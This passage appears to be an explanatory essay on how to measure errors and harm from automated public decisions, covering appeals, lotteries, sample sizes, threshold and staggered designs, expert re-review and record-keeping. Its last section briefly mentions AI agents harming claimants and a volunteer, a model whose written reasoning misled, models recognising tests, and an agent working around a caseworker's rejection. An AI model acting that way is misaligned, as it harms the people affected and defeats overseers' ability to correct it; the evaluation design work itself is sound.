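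Autonomy can make the problem worse by removing a source of evidence. When a loan officer overrides some of the software's refusals, the bank sees whether those people repay. Once the software applies a fixed threshold alone, the bank gets no outcomes from anyone below it. Retraining may not help. In a simple example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only people who turn out well, so retraining on their data pushes it to the most extreme setting available.

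A lender could learn whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by accepting a small random share of them, though some would end up with debts they can't pay. A court could hardly justify releasing dangerous defendants at random.

Benefit claims are easier to study. Anna Pell's eligibility depends on her present condition, so an expert with the full evidence can determine it even after the agency has refused her. Benefits offices may therefore be a better place than banks or courts to measure autonomy's effect.

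### What appeals can show

The success rate of appeals depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions are wrong. Suppose two offices each refuse 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly, and the tribunal always reaches the right answer. In each office, 5% of the 9,500 people who were correctly refused still appeal, so 475 appeals fail.

One office has a simple appeal form, and 60% of the wrongly refused use it. Of its 775 appeals, 300 (39%) succeed. The other has a long form that only 20% of the wrongly refused complete, so 100 of its 575 appeals (17%) succeed. The second office looks more accurate only because its refusals are harder to appeal.

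The success rate also depends on what the tribunal is allowed to change. If it can correct a wrong entry but not a bad rule, and half the errors come from the rule, the rate at the office with the simple form drops to 19%.

Successful appeals give a minimum number of wrong refusals. If 300 people win, at least 300 refusals were wrong, provided the tribunal was right. The funding decisions that Australia's health department changed on review are best read as a minimum count of errors.

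### Assigning cases by lottery

The most direct design randomly assigns claims to three groups. In the unaided group, a caseworker decides without the software. In the advised group, the caseworker sees its recommendation before deciding. In the automated group, the software decides. The difference between the advised and automated groups is autonomy's contribution, as in the matched pair of offices, and the difference between the unaided and advised groups is the effect of the advice.

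An experiment in car lending can't isolate autonomy's contribution because it had no group of human underwriters advised by software. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied an American lender that randomly sent about 2 million loan applications to either software or human underwriters. The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default. In the version published in 2025, Jansen and colleagues report that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones.

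The lender learned a lot from this, but the results provide little evidence of whether applicants were harmed. Only about 140,000 applications became loans, so there are no repayment records for the other 93%. The software also charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit may have come from borrowers paying more. This difference in pricing means the two groups didn't follow the same rule.

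*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) describes a smaller experiment that covers all three arrangements. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians to choose psychiatric treatments for fictitious patients, and an expert panel defined the right answers. Clinicians did about equally well with and without the system's recommendation, and in both cases they did worse than the system alone. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who didn't. No patient's health depended on the answers, which made the experiment easy to justify but may have changed how carefully the clinicians chose.

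An agency can't ethically let untested software cut off people's income to measure how many lose their homes. The automated group therefore needs a safety check, such as an official who can stop a refusal before it goes out. Because this check puts a person back into the process, researchers should count the software's original decision even when the official stopped it. They can then measure the software's errors without making anyone suffer them, but they have to use other evidence to estimate the harm those errors would have caused.

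Consent is also a problem, because someone who needs the benefit can't freely refuse the agency's terms. In the EU, the agency would probably also need a law authorising the automated decisions. A milder trial would let the software grant claims on its own but never refuse them. Nobody would lose income because of an automated decision, but the trial would only measure wrongful grants.

### How many cases a trial needs

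Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong in the automated group and review would reduce this to 4%. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.05 and *p*₂ is 0.04. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700 cases per group. Three groups need about 20,000. An agency whose software recommends 2,000 refusals a month would need ten months to collect them.

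The Dane County bail trial had about 945 cases in each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider that reasonable because the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases. At that rate, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about six percentage points. If 5% of decisions were wrong, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if review cut the error rate by about half. It could easily miss a fall from 5% to 4%, which would spare 1,000 people a wrong decision in every 100,000 refusals.

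Assigning caseworkers rather than individual claims requires more cases, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If each caseworker handles 100 claims and the correlation between her decisions is 0.01, the study needs almost twice as many cases (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99). The agency may still prefer to assign caseworkers, because someone who sees recommendations for some claims may remember their pattern when she decides others unaided.

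### Rare disasters

Trials are much worse at ruling out rare, severe harm. Suppose researchers see no such harm in 3,000 cases. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, so the researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

| Cases with no severe harm | Highest rate still plausible | Severe harms per million decisions at that rate |
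|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The first two rows match the plan for a programme in Utah, where Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months. This record is reassuring only about common harms, and a clinician had to authorise every request during that period.

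The calculation also assumes that harms occur independently. A database fault could produce thousands of wrong refusals in one night, so 3,000 cases from a quiet month provide only one month's evidence about that danger. An agency could learn more from a drill in which it removes records from a copy of the system or sets an incorrect threshold, then times how long staff take to notice. Testers in Utah did something similar by trying to misuse Doctronic's system, and found potential vulnerabilities. The state's AI office thinks the safeguards substantially limit the danger to typical users.

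Perrone's Associated Press article, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to halt the programme because of side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), called each agreement of this kind "a controlled test". The control is supervision, which Doctronic will relax in three phases. As the state and the company describe them, none of the phases includes a comparison group of patients whose doctors renew prescriptions in the usual way.

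### Thresholds and staggered starts

Some systems already allow a comparison without assigning cases by lottery. Canada's immigration department uses software to approve the eligibility part of routine applications for visitor records, and sends the rest to officers. If the software scores applications and approves those above 80, an application at 80.1 is almost the same as one at 79.9. A jump in wrong approvals at 80 would therefore be due to automation. Because the department changes nothing for the study, the comparison raises few ethical problems beyond access to private files.

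Comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff works only if nobody can move cases across it. In the car-loan experiment, stricter terms applied to loans above 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters favoured loans just below that limit, including unusually risky ones.

The comparison also works only for cases near the threshold, which may be the least troubling ones. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* states that the department's tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal, so researchers couldn't use them to study automated refusals. An officer can also overturn a tool's finding on eligibility before making the final decision. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, so outsiders would need its help to find the threshold, if there is one.

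A staggered introduction can cover more kinds of case. Suppose an agency restores human override in half its regions in January and in the rest in July. By June, wrongful decisions have fallen from 6% to 4.5% in the first regions and from 6% to 5.5% in the others. The half-point fall in the waiting regions must have another cause, so subtracting it from the 1.5-point fall in the first regions gives an estimated effect of one point. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, includes the effects of changes in how staff and applicants behave, which a lottery among single cases may miss. But it assumes that both sets of regions would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is more believable if the agency chooses the order at random.

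Australia could use this design when it opens its planned review route for aged-care funding. Some people would wait longer for a safeguard, but the government could defend the delay if it lacked the staff to open the route everywhere at once. Removing a working override just to measure the damage would be much harder to defend.

Canada has already introduced automation in its immigration system in stages. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, the department began a project for spouses applying from within Canada in spring 2021 and extended its use of such tools to other spousal applications in May 2024. The programmes differ, though, and the pandemic affected immigration during those years. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei used the pandemic to study how automated car lending performed when the data suddenly became less reliable, applying both threshold and difference-in-differences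 methods.

### Having experts decide again

All these designs require someone to determine which decisions were wrong. For benefit claims, the best method is to have experts judge a random sample of files without knowing the original decision or who made it. Their answers show what share of refusals were wrong (*e*). If reviewers handled the same files, the answers also show what share of the wrong refusals the reviewers overturned (*c*) and what share of the right refusals they overturned (*m*).

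Experts make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the measured error rate when real errors are rare. Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong, and the experts miss 10% of those but also object to 3% of the correct ones. They would report an error rate of 7.35%, and more than a third of the refusals they counted as wrong would be correct. Having two experts read each file separately, and a third settle disagreements, would reduce these mistakes.

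An agency that keeps its reviewers can often manage with a smaller sample. It knows what the software recommended in every case, so the advised and automated results differ only where a reviewer overrode the software. If experts re-decide 400 overridden refusals, they can estimate the share of those refusals that were wrong to within about five percentage points. In the benefit example, review does more good than harm if that share is above 40%. A finding of 55% would be clearly above that threshold, but 41% would be too close to tell, given the margin of error. This method leaves out anything reviewers change before the software runs, such as the answers that Polish counsellors typed in.

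DWP already does part of this. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the British government's public register of algorithms, describes how staff receive a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen requests. They see no risk score, and nobody tells them that a model made the referral, which removes much of the pressure to agree. This arrangement has also shown that the model flagged people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, although staff were less likely to refuse their requests. The department decided to retrain the model.

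DWP counts a flag as correct when a member of staff later refuses the payment. If the staff and the model have the same bias, DWP will count the resulting mistakes as correct flags. An independent panel would have to re-decide some of the same requests to find out whether this is happening.

Utah's results have a similar weakness. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription. When they wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one doctor approved the renewal. Because second doctors didn't check the approvals, their reviews could only raise the approval rate. If they had checked the approvals and objected to 5% of them, about 92% of the renewals would have remained approved. The state has begun its own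 review, which could correct for this if its doctors don't know what the AI recommended.

Germany's tax offices could also provide evidence. German law has allowed fully automated tax assessments since January 2017, as *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains, with officials checking the returns that software marks as risky. The law also requires tax offices to pick enough other returns at random for a full check. Those checks could show how often the software misses mistakes, including ones that cost the taxpayer money. The technical details of the risk systems are secret, so the tax authorities would have to do the study themselves or give researchers access.

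Re-deciding files raises few ethical problems, but once the experts conclude that Pell qualifies, the agency has a duty to pay her.

### The records to keep

Most of these studies depend on records that an agency must start keeping before anyone suspects a fault.

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Override log | The software's result, the reviewer's result and the reason, including cases where the two agree | How often reviewers correct errors and how often they create them |
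| Time per review | When the reviewer opened the file, what she opened and when she decided | Whether anyone could have checked the case |
| Correction delay | When a wrong decision took effect, when someone noticed and when the agency put it right | How long people bear the harm |
| Severity and reversibility | Lost income, debts, housing or treatment, and what a later payment couldn't restore | The harm done by each error |

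The time spent on each review matters because, as Barot notes, people with very little time tend to follow the algorithm. But a long recorded time doesn't necessarily mean a careful review, since the caseworker may have left the file open without reading it.

The delay in correcting wrongful decisions is easy to understate. Suppose an agency corrects 60 of 100 wrongful refusals after a median of two months and never discovers the other 40. The two-month median covers only the 60 people whose refusals were corrected. Reviewing a random sample of old refusals would reveal some of the other 40.

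Keeping a log can also change how often caseworkers disagree with the algorithm, as the on-screen warning in Poland's job centres may have done. An agency could avoid this by recording agreement in as much detail as disagreement, and by giving researchers the log without the caseworkers' names.

### What public registers leave out

Algorithm registers could publish such figures, but their entries can lack detail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examined the register of one Dutch municipality, which listed 18 systems in use. The study had eight participants, from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and campaign groups. The entry for Avola, the advisory benefits tool, indicated that the municipality had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but it gave only the word "Yes" for each assessment and none of the findings.

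The researchers obtained the fundamental-rights assessment from the municipality. They found neither evidence of rights violations nor an error rate. When asked how it measured errors, the municipality had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, so perhaps nobody ever looks at them together. If 30 caseworkers each received one complaint about the same fault, all 30 might treat it as an isolated mistake.

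The study covers one register in one city, and registers can still be useful. It cites evidence that having to fill one in leads organisations to take stock of their systems and risks. An entry can also give officials notice of a system. Perrone reports that the head of Utah's medical licensing board learned about Doctronic from the news after its launch.

The British entry for the advances model is much fuller than the Dutch one, but a reader still couldn't estimate the harm from it. DWP withholds the scale of use, which Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts at about a million people in one year. The entry describes the model as about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection, without giving either rate. If staff refuse 2% of the random requests, they refuse about 6% of the flagged ones, so about 94% of the people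 flagged had done nothing to justify a refusal. If they refuse 20% of the random requests, that share falls to about 40%. The harm to these people is usually small, since the median delay is one day, but a reader can't tell how many of them there are without the rates.

A more useful entry would show how many decisions took effect without review, how often reviewers changed a result, what a blind check found and how long corrections took. None of these figures would reveal the fraud rules that governments want to protect.

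### What agents require

For an agent, researchers need more than a log of results and overrides. To study the overpayment agent, they would also need its goal, tools and permissions, a time-stamped record of every letter, phone call and change to a payment, and each version of the model and its instructions. MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have lacked that version history. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, but it can mislead, as Claude Mythos 5's did, so the record of actions should count for more.

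Experts would have to judge whole runs instead of single decisions, because the Christmas letters would pass any check that looked at one payment at a time. Some of the harm may fall on people who have no file at the agency, like the volunteer MJ Rathbun attacked, so the agency would need to give outsiders a way to report it.

A large number of cases can make the evidence about an agent's choices look stronger than it is. If an agent chooses one letter and sends it to 3,000 claimants, researchers have observed only one choice of method. To show that it picks a harmful method less than 0.1% of the time, they would need about 3,000 separate runs with no harmful choice. Most of these runs would have to be simulations, which some models recognise as tests. The earlier runs would also become weaker evidence if the model, tools or goal changed.

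A trial of autonomy would give the agent the same goal and tools in two groups of offices, and have caseworkers approve its plan and main steps in only one group. The researchers would also have to record what the agent did after each rejection. Otherwise, if a caseworker rejected a Christmas deadline and the agent set one in August instead, they would count the rejection as a successful override, though the claimants would be hardly better off.
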